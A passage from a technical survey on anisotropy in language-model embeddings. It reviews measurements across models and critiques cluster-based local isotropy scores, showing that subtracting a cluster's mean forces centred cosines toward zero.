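| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec (static) | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |

RoBERTa and XLNet are transformers of the same size as BERT. In XLNet's last layer, the coordinate that contributes most to anisotropy averages 180, while the other coordinates average −0.084.

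A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every cosine equally and leave the ranking of pairs almost unchanged. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the largest contributors, recomputed the cosines and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained. After removing one coordinate, the new cosines explained 4.6% of the variation in BERT's layer 11, 82% in GPT-2's last layer and 99.8% in word2vec. Removing three coordinates lowered the GPT-2 figure to 23%. In the late layers of these transformers, a few coordinates determine both the average cosine and which pairs look similar.

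The coordinates that dominate cosine similarity have much less effect on the model's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel found this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring the change in the predicted word probabilities.

This work shows where the offset is but not what causes it, and Timkey and van Schijndel state that a causal explanation was not their goal. The result also depends on the choice of axes, because rotating the whole space leaves every cosine unchanged but can spread an offset of 180 in one coordinate over all 768. Machina and Mercer raise this problem and report finding no connection between isotropy and outlier dimensions in the final layer normalisations they studied.

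### Self-attention

Godey and colleagues argue that the transformer architecture itself tends to make embeddings anisotropic. In the speech transformers they tested, the mean cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer, whereas the cosine of two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.036. Most of the image transformers they tested were anisotropic in some layers, but MiT was isotropic and ViT had low mean cosines in every layer. Most image networks built mainly on convolutions, which combine neighbouring patches with fixed weights, were isotropic.

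To look for a mechanism, they took a single BERT layer with random weights and fed it random embeddings, adding the same offset vector to each and varying its length. The outputs had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than the inputs at every offset length, including zero. As the offset grew, attention concentrated on fewer tokens.

An attention layer computes vectors called queries and keys from the hidden states. Token $i$ attends to token $j$ according to the dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$, and a softmax turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. Godey and colleagues followed MultiBERT, a set of BERT models with saved checkpoints, through training. In almost every attention head, the mean query and the mean key drifted into the same or opposite directions, their dot product grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper overall. They take this as a sign that training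 favours sharp attention, which pushes the hidden states off centre.

One step in this account needs correcting. If $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ are the means, the score is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \bar q \cdot \bar k + (q_i - \bar q) \cdot \bar k + q_i \cdot (k_j - \bar k)$$

The first two terms are the same for all $j$, so they cancel in the softmax. Growth in $\bar q \cdot \bar k$ therefore cannot sharpen attention by itself. A long mean query can sharpen it by magnifying differences between keys along its direction, which may be what happened in the untrained layer.

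Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show a correlation and do not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Self-attention also cannot be the only cause of anisotropy, because ELMo, a recurrent network, was anisotropic in every layer above its input.

They also report that in some models, such as the speech model HuBERT, the mean cosine does not rise with the length of the mean vector from layer to layer, and conclude that a shared drift does not always explain anisotropy. But in a large sample, the mean cosine equals the squared length of the average of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1, so a high mean cosine always implies a shared direction. The length of the unscaled mean also depends on the lengths of the hidden states, which can change between layers and hide this relationship.

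### Learning dynamics

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) look for the origin of anisotropy in the geometry of gradients. They assume that nearby vectors lie close to a curved, low-dimensional surface. Moving a short distance $t$ from a point on that surface produces a displacement of about $t$ tangent to the surface and, because of the curvature, about $t^2$ perpendicular to it. At $t = 0.1$, the tangent part is roughly ten times as large.

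The gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and the layer's input, so it has the same imbalance. Training therefore strengthens the weights along tangent directions, later outputs depend more on those directions, and the next gradients align with them even more closely. The effect should be strongest for frequent tokens if their vectors stay close to their centres. Across saved checkpoints of the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the correlation between a token's log frequency and its average distance from its centre was about −0.5. It was −0.2 in the smaller EuroBERT model and 0.1 in the larger.

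Bernas and colleagues then tested the gradients of ten models. They estimated the tangent directions for a token from the leading principal components of its hidden states in the first 30% of training, and compared the gradient's strength along these directions and along an equal number of perpendicular ones. The gradient was often at least ten times as strong along the tangent directions. In most models the effect weakened late in training. At the input to the last layer of the larger EuroBERT, for example, the ratio fell from 20.6 to 1.6, though at the first layer of ModernCamemBERT it rose from 225 to 419. Because they drew only 20 random comparison subspaces, the smallest possible $p$-value was 1/21, or 0.048.

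The comparison is less informative than these ratios suggest. The gradient contains the layer's input as a factor, so it will tend to be larger along the directions in which the input varies most, which are by definition the leading principal components. A high ratio would therefore be likely in any model with anisotropic inputs, whatever the cause. The theory also starts from vectors with the mean subtracted, so it could explain why variance concentrates in a few directions but does little to explain the offset behind a high mean cosine. Bernas and colleagues add that their analysis holds only for small $t$ and may fail late in training, but they argue that the pattern forms early and persists.

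### The Pythia models

The Pythia models are evidence against the claim that transformers must be anisotropic. They have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and, like GPT-2, predict the next token. Machina and Mercer measured them on text from the models' training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the hidden states after the final normalisation had a mean cosine of 0.14. The unembedding matrices of models with at least 410 million parameters had partition scores between 0.73 and 0.82, whereas the previous best for any transformer was 0.52. Subtracting the mean brought these scores close to 1, so most of the remaining anisotropy came from the nonzero mean.

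The isotropy appears only in some layers and some models. In the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, the mean cosine similarity between hidden states is high in the middle layers and falls sharply in the last layer and the final normalisation. The two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, are strongly anisotropic at the output.

Machina and Mercer use these results to criticise the likelihood account. The proof by Gao and colleagues describes the best possible solution, which gradient descent may never reach. When a model predicts confidently, $p_j - y_j$ is close to zero for every token and the vectors barely move. If the hidden states point in many directions, so do the pushes away from them, which partly cancel. Under the likelihood account, anisotropy should increase steadily during training, but this did not happen in any Pythia model. The unembedding matrix of the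 smallest model became more isotropic at first, then less isotropic from about a third of the way through training, and ended almost completely anisotropic. Machina and Mercer explain the last stage as a runaway effect in which the pushes add up once the hidden states share a direction, but they do not know what triggers it.

Machina and Mercer attribute the isotropy of the large models to the final normalisation. These models keep the offset $b$ small relative to the gain $g$, which shrinks the component that all final hidden states share. Separate input and output matrices may also help, since all Pythia models have them. However, this includes the two anisotropic Pythia models. GPT-NeoX-20B also has separate matrices but is clearly less isotropic, despite its similar architecture and training data. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without tied embeddings,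 an experiment that Machina and Mercer call for.

### Measurements from 2026

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured the cosine similarity between random pairs of token hidden states in 21 open next-token prediction models from five families. They used text in ten languages and 5,000 pairs per layer. The mean cosine exceeded 0.85 in the middle layers of every model, although in XGLM-4.5B it also dipped to 0.57 partway through. In four of the families it dropped sharply in the last two layers. Razzhigaev and colleagues, who measured anisotropy by the first principal component's share of variance, also found that it peaks in the middle layers of next-token prediction models.

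Holmström and colleagues also counted the principal components needed to reach 98% of the variance. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 dimensions and a mean cosine of 0.99, but the count was 3,477 for OPT-6.7B and two for Qwen3-8B, the lowest their procedure allows. Hidden states that point in nearly the same direction can therefore vary across most dimensions or almost entirely within two. Explanations based on a drifting mean suit OPT better, and those based on a few dominant directions suit Qwen3 better, so a single cause for all transformers looks unlikely.

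Input embedding tables give a different picture. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, computed the mean cosine between rows of the table, before any layer has acted on them, for six open models:

| Model | Mean cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
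| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.01 | 0.25 |

Shravan describes GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times more anisotropic than the next model, excluding SmolLM2. That ratio compares the lengths of the mean vectors, which depend on the scale of the embedding table. Dividing the length of the mean vector by the square root of the mean cosine gives a rough estimate of the typical row length, about 100 for GPT-OSS-120B and about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B. The mean vector of GPT-OSS-120B is short relative to its rows, and its table is among the more isotropic when only direction is measured.

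High mean cosines also occur outside transformers. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) studied Mamba-130M, which has no self-attention and instead updates a recurrent state as it reads each token. With the model's weights unchanged, they found a mean cosine of 0.9999 between the raw states for different sentences. For text embeddings made by averaging the network's outputs, the mean cosine was 0.9966 over 1,500 sentence pairs from a similarity benchmark but 0.453 over ten unrelated sentences. Benchmark pairs are often related in meaning, which raises their cosine, and ten sentences are too few to establish a typical value. Wagh and Singh suspect that the state matrices push every input in the same direction, but they have not tested this and studied only one model.

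If anisotropy means a high mean cosine, middle-layer hidden states in open models are still generally anisotropic, but the input tables of most of the models Shravan measured and the final hidden states of the larger Pythia models are not. If it means uneven variance, Qwen3-8B is far more anisotropic than OPT-6.7B. These measurements all require a model's weights, so they leave out the strongest current systems, whose weights are not public.

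## How isotropy is measured inside clusters

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) ask why language models work so well if most of their contextual embeddings point the same way, as high mean cosines suggest. In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, they argue that the space contains isotropy in isolated clusters and on low-dimensional manifolds.

Measured isotropy depends on the choice of origin. Like the four points shifted to (10, 10), the vectors in a compact group can be nearly parallel when measured from a distant origin and still point in evenly spread directions when measured from their own centre. A narrow cone can therefore contain local regions in which the vectors are well spread.

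### Clusters and manifolds

Cai and colleagues concluded from mean cosines that earlier layers are more isotropic than later ones. Rudman and colleagues recreated their set-up with contextual embeddings of tokens in WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. They found no significant fall in IsoScore from early to late layers, and the score was below 0.18 for every model. The trend across layers therefore reflects the vectors' shared offset more than their spread.

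A manifold is a curved surface with few dimensions of its own in a space that may have many. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates are enough to give a position on it. That number is the sheet's intrinsic dimension, and Cai and colleagues used estimates of it in their analysis. Rudman and colleagues estimated it with a method by Levina and Bickel, which looks at the distances $T_1 \le T_2 \le \dots \le T_q$ from a vector $x$ to its $q$ nearest neighbours:

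$$\hat m(x) = \left[\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{j=1}^{q-1} \ln\frac{T_q}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

The method works because the number of neighbours within a distance $r$ grows roughly as $r^m$ on an $m$-dimensional surface. On a line, about half of the neighbours lie within half the distance to the farthest one. In ten dimensions only about one in a thousand does, so the distances are nearly equal, the logarithms are small and the estimate is high.

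*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) cites Cai and colleagues as evidence that language models compress their inputs onto manifolds with orders of magnitude fewer dimensions than the embedding vectors. *Less is More* (2025) estimates local intrinsic dimensions across datasets and stages of training to track how models generalise and how fine-tuning changes them.

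A cluster on a low-dimensional manifold can be locally isotropic if isotropy means a mean cosine near zero, but not if it means variance spread evenly across all dimensions. For example, a cluster that forms a flat, round disc in a 768-dimensional space has a mean cosine of 0 when measured from its centre. Its IsoScore is only 0.0013, because it has variance in only two dimensions.

### The procedure

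Studies of local isotropy differ in their details, but most follow the same steps:

1. Run a set of texts through the model and collect the vectors from one layer.
2. Choose the number of clusters.
3. Assign each vector to a cluster.
4. Subtract the mean of each cluster from the vectors in it.
5. Compute the cosines between vectors in the same cluster, average them within each cluster, and average the results over the clusters.

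There is no standard way to choose the number of clusters in step 2. Ceccherini and colleagues used the silhouette score. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, reported results for several numbers of clusters. For their separate method of correcting the vectors, they tried numbers between 5 and 30 and kept the one that gave the best results on a sentence similarity benchmark, which was 10 for GPT-2 and 27 for both BERT and RoBERTa. A number chosen this way depends on the task and need not match any natural grouping of the vectors.

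Step 3 usually relies on k-means or a Gaussian mixture. The mixture can fit elongated clusters, but it has far more parameters to estimate. The text vectors in one of the image generators that Kang and colleagues studied have 1,536 coordinates, so the full covariance matrix of a single cluster has about 1.18 million distinct entries. An ordinary sample of tokens is too small to determine that many, so analysts have to simplify the matrix, for example by keeping only its diagonal, or reduce the number of dimensions first. Keeping only the diagonal loses some of the mixture's advantage, because the clusters can then stretch only along the coordinate axes.

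With a mixture, the mean in step 4 can also be computed in two ways. The fitted mean $\mu_k$ is a weighted average over all the vectors, including those that belong mostly to other clusters. Kang and colleagues instead subtract the plain average of the vectors assigned to the cluster, as after k-means. The two means are close when the clusters are well separated but can differ when they overlap.

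### The local isotropy score

Kang and colleagues credit their measure to Cai and colleagues. They write it as

$$\xi_{\text{local}} = 1 - \left|\,\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i \neq j}\big[\cos(\dot e_i^{\,c},\, \dot e_j^{\,c})\big]\Big]\right|, \qquad \dot e_i^{\,c} = e_i - \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{j \in c} e_j$$

Here $c$ is a cluster, $|c|$ is the number of vectors in it, and $\dot e_i^{\,c}$ is vector $i$ minus the cluster's mean. The inner average is over pairs of different vectors in one cluster, and the outer average is over clusters. A score of 1 means that the average centred cosine is zero.

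The calculation can be illustrated with eight points: the four points around (10, 10) and a second group of the same shape around (10, −10). The mean cosine over all 28 pairs is 0.427. Pairs within a group average 0.997, and pairs from different groups average 0 because the two groups lie in perpendicular directions. Subtracting each group's mean turns both groups into the original four points around the origin, whose cosines average −1/3. The local isotropy score is therefore 1 − |−1/3|, or 0.667. Both groups are perfectly even, so the score is below 1 only because each group has four points. A low score for a cluster with a handful of members may likewise reflect its size.

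The formula's outer average gives every cluster the same weight, so a cluster of ten rare tokens counts as much as one of ten thousand commas. The absolute value comes after both averages, so positive and negative cluster averages can cancel. If one cluster averages 0.2 and another −0.2, the score is 1. Taking the absolute value of each cluster's average first would give 0.8.

The centring step is also easy to leave out of a summary. Kang and colleagues describe the earlier finding as low cosine similarity within each cluster, but this holds only for centred vectors. Clustering alone raises the similarity within clusters, as in the eight-point example.

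### A test with k-means and the partition score

Rajaee and Pilehvar ran an independent test using the partition score instead of the mean cosine. They took contextual embeddings from GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa on the development set of the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. They grouped the vectors with k-means, subtracted each cluster's mean and computed the score. Because k-means depends on its starting centres, they averaged five runs for each number of clusters. The uncentred figures in the first row match the ones they give for each model's last layer.

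| Treatment of the vectors | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| One mean subtracted from all | 2.5 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 clusters, each centred | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 6 clusters, each centred | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.125 | 0.453 |
| 9 clusters, each centred | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 clusters, each centred | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

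The second row separates the effect of centring from that of clustering. Subtracting a single mean raised BERT's score about 200-fold, and splitting the vectors into 20 centred clusters raised it another 26-fold. Rajaee and Pilehvar describe the BERT and RoBERTa spaces as almost isotropic after clustering, which overstates BERT's score of 0.26. GPT-2's score stayed at practically zero for every number of clusters, and subtracting a single mean lowered it. Centring can lower the score because the farthest vectors dominate the sum of exponentials, and moving the origin can put those vectors farther from it.

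The GPT-2 result contradicts Cai and colleagues, and Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the choice of measure explains the disagreement. Their plot shows that GPT-2's vectors lie around a horizontal line even after local centring. The mean cosine is then near zero although the vectors vary along hardly more than one dimension, as with the line among the three test clouds. Rajaee and Pilehvar give the same explanation for their disagreement with Ethayarajh over input layers, where they found GPT-2 to be the most isotropic of their three models.

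This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly by computing centred cosines on their own clusters. The two studies also used different texts as well as different measures.

Without the plot, a score near zero would not show that GPT-2's clusters are elongated, because the partition score also depends on how long the vectors are. After centring, the projections onto any direction average zero, so their exponentials average at least 1. A score of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ therefore requires a direction along which the exponentials average at least about $e^{107}$, which means that at least one GPT-2 vector lies about 107 units or more from its cluster's mean. If all the vectors were shrunk until the farthest lay 1 unit from its cluster's mean, the score could not fall below $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, whatever the shape of the clusters. The correction method gives better evidence of elongation.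 After Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the 30 leading directions from each cluster, the score on the STS Benchmark was 0.70.

Vector length also makes the rise for BERT and RoBERTa harder to interpret. Splitting a set into more clusters brings the vectors closer to their centres, and shorter deviations raise the partition score even if the shape stays the same. For a centred normal cloud, BERT's score of 0.010 with one mean corresponds to a difference of 9.2 between the largest and smallest variance, and its score of 0.262 with 20 clusters corresponds to a difference of 2.7. Shortening every deviation by 46% would produce the whole increase for BERT, and shortening by 65% would do so for RoBERTa. These percentages are rough because real embeddings are not normally distributed, but we cannot tell from the table how much of the rise comes from rounder clusters and how much from smaller ones. The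 rescaled partition score of Durdy and colleagues, which divides by the average distance from the mean, would remove most of this ambiguity.

### Clusters of invoices

Cai and colleagues used token vectors, as did Rajaee and Pilehvar. Ceccherini and colleagues applied the local procedure to text embeddings, with one vector for each of their 2,168 invoices. The invoices came from seven clients of the accountancy firm and fell into 12 accounting categories, such as purchases and motor repairs. Each invoice appeared in three formats. The short format gave only the vendor's name, date and price. The full format added descriptions of the items bought, and the labelled format also named each field, with labels such as "Vendor Name" and "Price".

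| Mean cosine over all pairs | Short | Full | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformer | 0.365 | 0.282 | 0.496 |
| DeBERTa, averaged hidden states | 0.973 | 0.933 | 0.949 |
| DeBERTa, classification token | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

All nine spaces are globally anisotropic, though to very different degrees. Part of a high mean cosine can come from the texts themselves. The labelled format puts the same seven words into every invoice, and with it the sentence transformer's mean cosine rose from 0.282 to 0.496.

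Ceccherini and colleagues then compared invoices in the same k-means cluster with invoices in different clusters, and repeated the comparison within clusters after subtracting the cluster means.

| Format and model | Clusters | Same cluster | Different clusters | Same cluster, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, sentence transformer | 59 | 0.708 | 0.265 | −0.015 |
| Full, DeBERTa averaged | 2 | 0.942 | 0.841 | 0.002 |
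| Labelled, sentence transformer | 60 | 0.823 | 0.476 | −0.031 |
| Labelled, DeBERTa averaged | 2 | 0.953 | 0.864 | 0.000 |

The centred cosines are all close to zero. Ceccherini and colleagues conclude that the embedding space is a globally anisotropic manifold made up of locally isotropic clusters, and that the earlier finding for tokens therefore extends to whole texts.

Ceccherini and colleagues also compared the clusters with the vendors' identities using normalised mutual information, which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. For the sentence transformer, the score was above 0.8 for vendors in all three formats and between 0.5 and 0.6 for accounting categories. The measure does not correct for chance, and with hundreds of vendors and about 60 clusters, even a random grouping would score above zero. Still, the sentence transformer's vectors grouped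 invoices more sharply by vendor than by category, even though it had not been trained on invoices. In the two longer formats, the classification token's vectors from DeBERTa instead split into two clusters that mainly separated long vectors from short ones.

Ceccherini and colleagues also subtracted the mean of each accounting category instead of each cluster. In the full format this gave centred cosines of 0.003 for the sentence transformer and 0.013 for DeBERTa, about as close to zero as with the k-means clusters. They infer that both groupings, by vendor and by category, cause the anisotropy. The uncentred cosines do not support this. If the clusters were the cause, vectors from different clusters would have cosines near zero, as in the eight-point example. In the full format these cosines average 0.265, almost the same as the 0.282 for all pairs, so most of the global anisotropy comes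 from an offset that the clusters share. The similar results for the two groupings are also weak evidence, because subtracting the mean of almost any sizeable group moves its average cosine towards zero.

The model with the higher local isotropy score did not have the more useful vectors. On the full format, Kang and colleagues' formula gives 0.985 for the sentence transformer and 0.998 for DeBERTa, but a simple classifier trained on the unchanged vectors assigned invoices to categories much better with the sentence transformer. Both models score close to 1, although one has 59 clusters that largely follow vendors and the other has only two. Ceccherini and colleagues caution that a comparison of two model families on one firm's data cannot explain why one set of vectors classifies better than another.

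## What subtracting a cluster's mean guarantees in advance

The near-zero centred cosines in the invoice study largely result from subtracting the cluster's mean. The centred vectors sum to zero, which is enough to keep their average cosine near zero unless the cluster is small or the vectors differ greatly in length.

### The algebra of centred cosines

Let $v_1, \dots, v_n$ be the vectors of one cluster after subtraction of its mean. Their sum is the zero vector, so its squared length is zero as well:

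$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} v_i \cdot v_j$$

The squared lengths are positive, so the dot products between different vectors must add up to a negative number. If every vector has length $r$, the squared lengths contribute $nr^2$, and the dot products are $r^2$ times the sum of the $n(n-1)$ cosines. Dividing gives

$$\overline{\cos} = -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

After a cluster's mean is subtracted from its n vectors, the average dot product between different vectors is exactly −1/(n − 1) times their average squared length. This holds for any cluster shape in any number of dimensions, even if the vectors are random numbers. The ratio is −1 for two vectors, −1/2 for three and −0.01 for 101.

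Abrahao (2026) proves this identity in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* while criticising a different kind of claim. In some trained image classifiers, the mean vectors of the $K$ classes spread out at equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$ between any two. An earlier version of the paper sorted tokens into ten categories, found an average cosine of about −0.10 between the category means, and treated its closeness to the ideal −0.111 as a sign of the same geometry in language models. But random groupings of the same vectors came as close or closer, and Abrahao withdrew that version before review. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the right reference value for a similar case, a cosine of −1/2, because three vectors of similar length that sum to about zero form angles near 120°, whereas independent random directions form angles near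 90°.

For vectors of unequal length, let $a_i = v_i / \|v_i\|$ be the same vectors scaled to length 1 and let $m$ be the mean of the $a_i$. Expanding the squared length of their sum gives $n^2\|m\|^2 = n + \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$, and therefore

$$\overline{\cos} = \frac{n\|m\|^2 - 1}{n - 1}$$

*Does a Shared Temperature Imply a Shared Angular Scale* (2026) derives the same expression for independent unit vectors and shows that its expected value is the squared length of the population's mean direction. A small sample alone therefore doesn't bias the average cosine. Four independent random directions have an expected average cosine of 0. The value −1/3 appears only because the subtracted mean is computed from the same four points. Leaving each vector out of its own mean doesn't help, because this only makes every centred vector $n/(n-1)$ times as long without changing its direction.

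The formula leaves one way to get a high average cosine, which is a long $m$. Writing $r_i$ for the length of $v_i$ and $\bar r$ for the average length, the fact that the $v_i$ add up to zero gives

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(1 - \frac{r_i}{\bar r}\right) a_i$$

So $\|m\|$ is at most the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their average. If this ratio is 0.2, $\|m\|^2$ is at most 0.04, and the average cosine of a cluster of 100 vectors is between −0.010 and 0.030. The local isotropy score is then at least 0.97, regardless of the vectors' directions.

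A long $m$ requires a lopsided cluster, with many short vectors on one side of the mean and a few long ones on the other.

### Four clusters

| Cluster | Average centred cosine | Local isotropy score | IsoScore of the shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points, half at each end of a line | −0.010 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4 points spaced evenly on a circle | −0.333 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 99 points bunched together and one far away | 0.960 | 0.04 | 0 |
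| 100 points drawn at random from a round 768-dimensional cloud | −0.010 | 0.99 | 1 |

The line and the round cloud get the same local isotropy score, although the line uses one dimension and the cloud uses 768. On the line, 50 unit vectors point one way and 50 the other, so $m$ is zero. If 70 points lie on one side of the mean and 30 on the other, $\|m\|$ is 0.4 and the score is still 0.85.

The four points on the circle, like those in the eight-point example, score low only because there are few of them. A cluster needs 11 vectors of equal length to reach a score of 0.9 and 101 to reach 0.99.

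In the lopsided cluster, the mean lies slightly off the bunch in the direction of the outlier. After centring, the 99 bunched points all point away from the outlier, which gives 4,851 pairs with cosine 1 and 99 pairs with cosine −1. This happens only when the outlier is very far away. Suppose the 99 points form a round ball in many dimensions. An outlier ten times as far from the ball's centre as a typical member accounts for half of the cluster's variance, but the score is still 0.998. At 100 times the distance the score falls to 0.53, and at 1,000 times to 0.05. The score can therefore be close to 1 even when one outlier dominates the covariance.

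The random sample matters most for interpreting published results. The shifted ball used earlier to compare the global scores has a mean cosine of 0.99. If 1,000 vectors from it are split at random into ten groups of 100, each group's mean is close to the ball's centre, the centred vectors have nearly equal lengths, and the local isotropy score is 0.99. A single featureless cloud away from the origin is therefore globally anisotropic and locally isotropic, even though its "clusters" are arbitrary.

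Random groups do not always score this well. If 90% of the vectors sit in one tight cluster and 10% in another, the whole set is lopsided around its mean. Large random groups then have an average centred cosine of about 0.64, which is the square of $\|m\|$ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The real clusters stay near zero if each is symmetric. In such a case the gap between the real and random groupings is informative about the data, though the score by itself is not.

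Averaging across clusters hides even more, because positive and negative cosines cancel. After its mean is subtracted, a cluster with two members has an average cosine of −1 and scores 0. Averaging that cosine with the one from the cluster with the outlier gives −0.02, so a space containing only these two clusters scores 0.98.

The score detects lopsided clusters and very small ones, unless their effects cancel, but it does not show whether the vectors spread over many directions.

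### Claims that rest on the score

Several authors have published parts of this criticism. Rajaee and Pilehvar concluded from GPT-2's line-like clusters that cosine might not be a proper measure of isotropy. Such clusters score well because any line with similar numbers of points on both sides of its mean has an average centred cosine near zero. Rudman and colleagues warned that centring makes embeddings look maximally isotropic on a cosine-based score without changing how their variance is distributed. Rudman and Eickhoff applied the point to Cai and colleagues, whom they list among those who hold that subtracting a mean restores isotropy. Their claim that the average cosine of zero-mean data is 0 whatever the distribution's shape is slightly too strong. The average dot product between independent draws is 0, but the 99 points and their outlier have zero mean and an average cosine of 0.96.

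The invoice study shows the problem in numbers. Ceccherini and colleagues read the near-zero centred cosines of DeBERTa's averaged hidden states as local isotropy, but their own principal component analysis points the other way:

| Components needed for 80% of the variance | Short | Full | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence transformer (384 dimensions) | 42 | 61 | 57 |
| DeBERTa, averaged hidden states (768) | 13 | 7 | 6 |
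| DeBERTa, classification token (768) | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If seven of 768 components hold at least 80% of the variance, the participation ratio is at most about 11, so IsoScore is at most 0.013. These figures describe all the invoices together, not single clusters. But subtracting cluster means cannot add variance in any direction, so at most 20% of the original variance can lie outside those seven components after centring. Even if the two cluster means accounted for half of all the variance, at least 60% of the remainder would still lie within the seven. The centred cosine can be near zero even when clusters are this flat.

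Cluster size also helps explain why DeBERTa scored higher than the sentence transformer. The sentence transformer's embeddings of 2,168 invoices were split into 59 clusters, with about 37 members each on average. If the centered vectors in a cluster of that size had equal lengths, their average cosine would be −0.028. The measured value was −0.015. DeBERTa had two clusters, and the same formula gives almost exactly zero for clusters with hundreds of members. The ranking of the two models by local isotropy may therefore reflect only the number of clusters chosen using the silhouette score.

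Kang and colleagues used the score to explain why their image generator handled unusual prompts better after they increased the variance of its text vectors. They standardised the vectors, multiplied them by a factor $\sigma$ and added the mean back, and they report that values of $\sigma$ above 1 raised the local isotropy score in successive blocks of the network. Changing $\sigma$ changes the length of every centred vector without changing its direction. If the clusters stay the same, the centred cosines cannot change, and neither can IsoScore, which they also report rising. The increase must have another cause, such as the standardisation, a different assignment to clusters, or what later blocks do with the longer vectors, so it is not evidence that the scaling itself spread the tokens over more directions.

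The same inference appears in work that isn't specifically about text embeddings. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal vectors into simpler features, and computes the mean cosine between k-means centres before and after centring. It fell from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160M and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the vision model DINOv2. The paper describes the values after centring as consistent with centres distributed isotropically around the origin, but they are equally consistent with centres along a line. This holds whether the analyst subtracts the average of the centres or the mean of all the data, because the data mean is the average of the centres weighted by cluster size, and Abrahao proves a weighted version of the identity. The paper's main point, that an uncentred offset inflates measures of how stable the features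 are, doesn't depend on this reading.

### What a centred cosine near zero does establish

Supporters of local isotropy can reply that centred cosines are a good way to answer a narrower question, namely where the similarity between members of a cluster comes from. Write a vector in cluster $c$ as $x = \mu_c + v$. A high cosine between two members could come from the common term $\mu_c$ or from further agreement between their deviations $v$. If the centred cosines average zero, all of the raw similarity comes from $\mu_c$. This matters for the puzzle that Cai and colleagues started from, because it means that vectors in a narrow cone are not near-copies of one another, and that their differences are small only compared with their distance from the origin.

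The reply is correct, and for GPT-2 or BERT it removes one reason to think that high cosines prevent a model from distinguishing tokens. But it does not show that the cluster means differ, because each $\mu_c$ contains the offset that all clusters share, and centring removes that offset along with any part specific to that cluster.

The uncentred cosines can separate the two. For the sentence transformer on full-format invoices, the average cosine is 0.265 between vectors in different clusters and 0.708 between vectors in the same cluster. If the vectors have similar lengths, roughly 27% of a vector's squared length comes from the shared offset, about 44% from the cluster's own position, and the remaining 29% from the deviation from the cluster's mean. The 44% is the evidence for clusters, because in a random grouping the same-cluster average would equal the average over all pairs and that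 share would be close to zero.

### Better tests

The obvious remedy is to measure variance inside each cluster. After centring, an analyst can compute IsoScore from the cluster's covariance matrix, or the partition score with the rescaling that Durdy and colleagues introduced so that vector length does not affect it. Durdy and colleagues score each cluster separately and average the scores, weighted by cluster size. Scores between 0 and 1 can't cancel as positive and negative cosines can, and the weighting stops tiny clusters from dominating the average. GPT-2's line-like clusters would get an IsoScore near 0.

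The analyst also has to keep all the dimensions. Kang and colleagues checked their result with IsoScore, which they noted is not a local measure. They projected all the tokens onto their leading principal components before computing the score, chose the number of components, $k$, for each block of the network, and used $k$ in place of the full dimension in the formula. Vectors that vary equally along two of 1,536 dimensions and hardly at all along the others would score about 1 if $k$ were 2, but 0.0007 in the full space. The truncated score measures how evenly variance is spread across the leading components and gives little information about how many there are.

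After centring, $n$ vectors span at most $n - 1$ dimensions, so a small cluster's IsoScore cannot exceed $(n-2)/(d-1)$. For an invoice cluster of 37 in 384 dimensions the ceiling is 0.09, even if the vectors come from a perfectly round distribution. The 100 points from the round cloud in the table would score only about 0.11. The partition score is also affected when it uses the eigenvectors as directions. Along any eigenvector outside the span, every projection is zero and the exponentials average exactly 1, the lowest value possible for centred data. The score then depends only on the most stretched direction. A cluster with one member has no centred cosine. An analyst should therefore report the size of every cluster next to its score and set aside those with only a few members.

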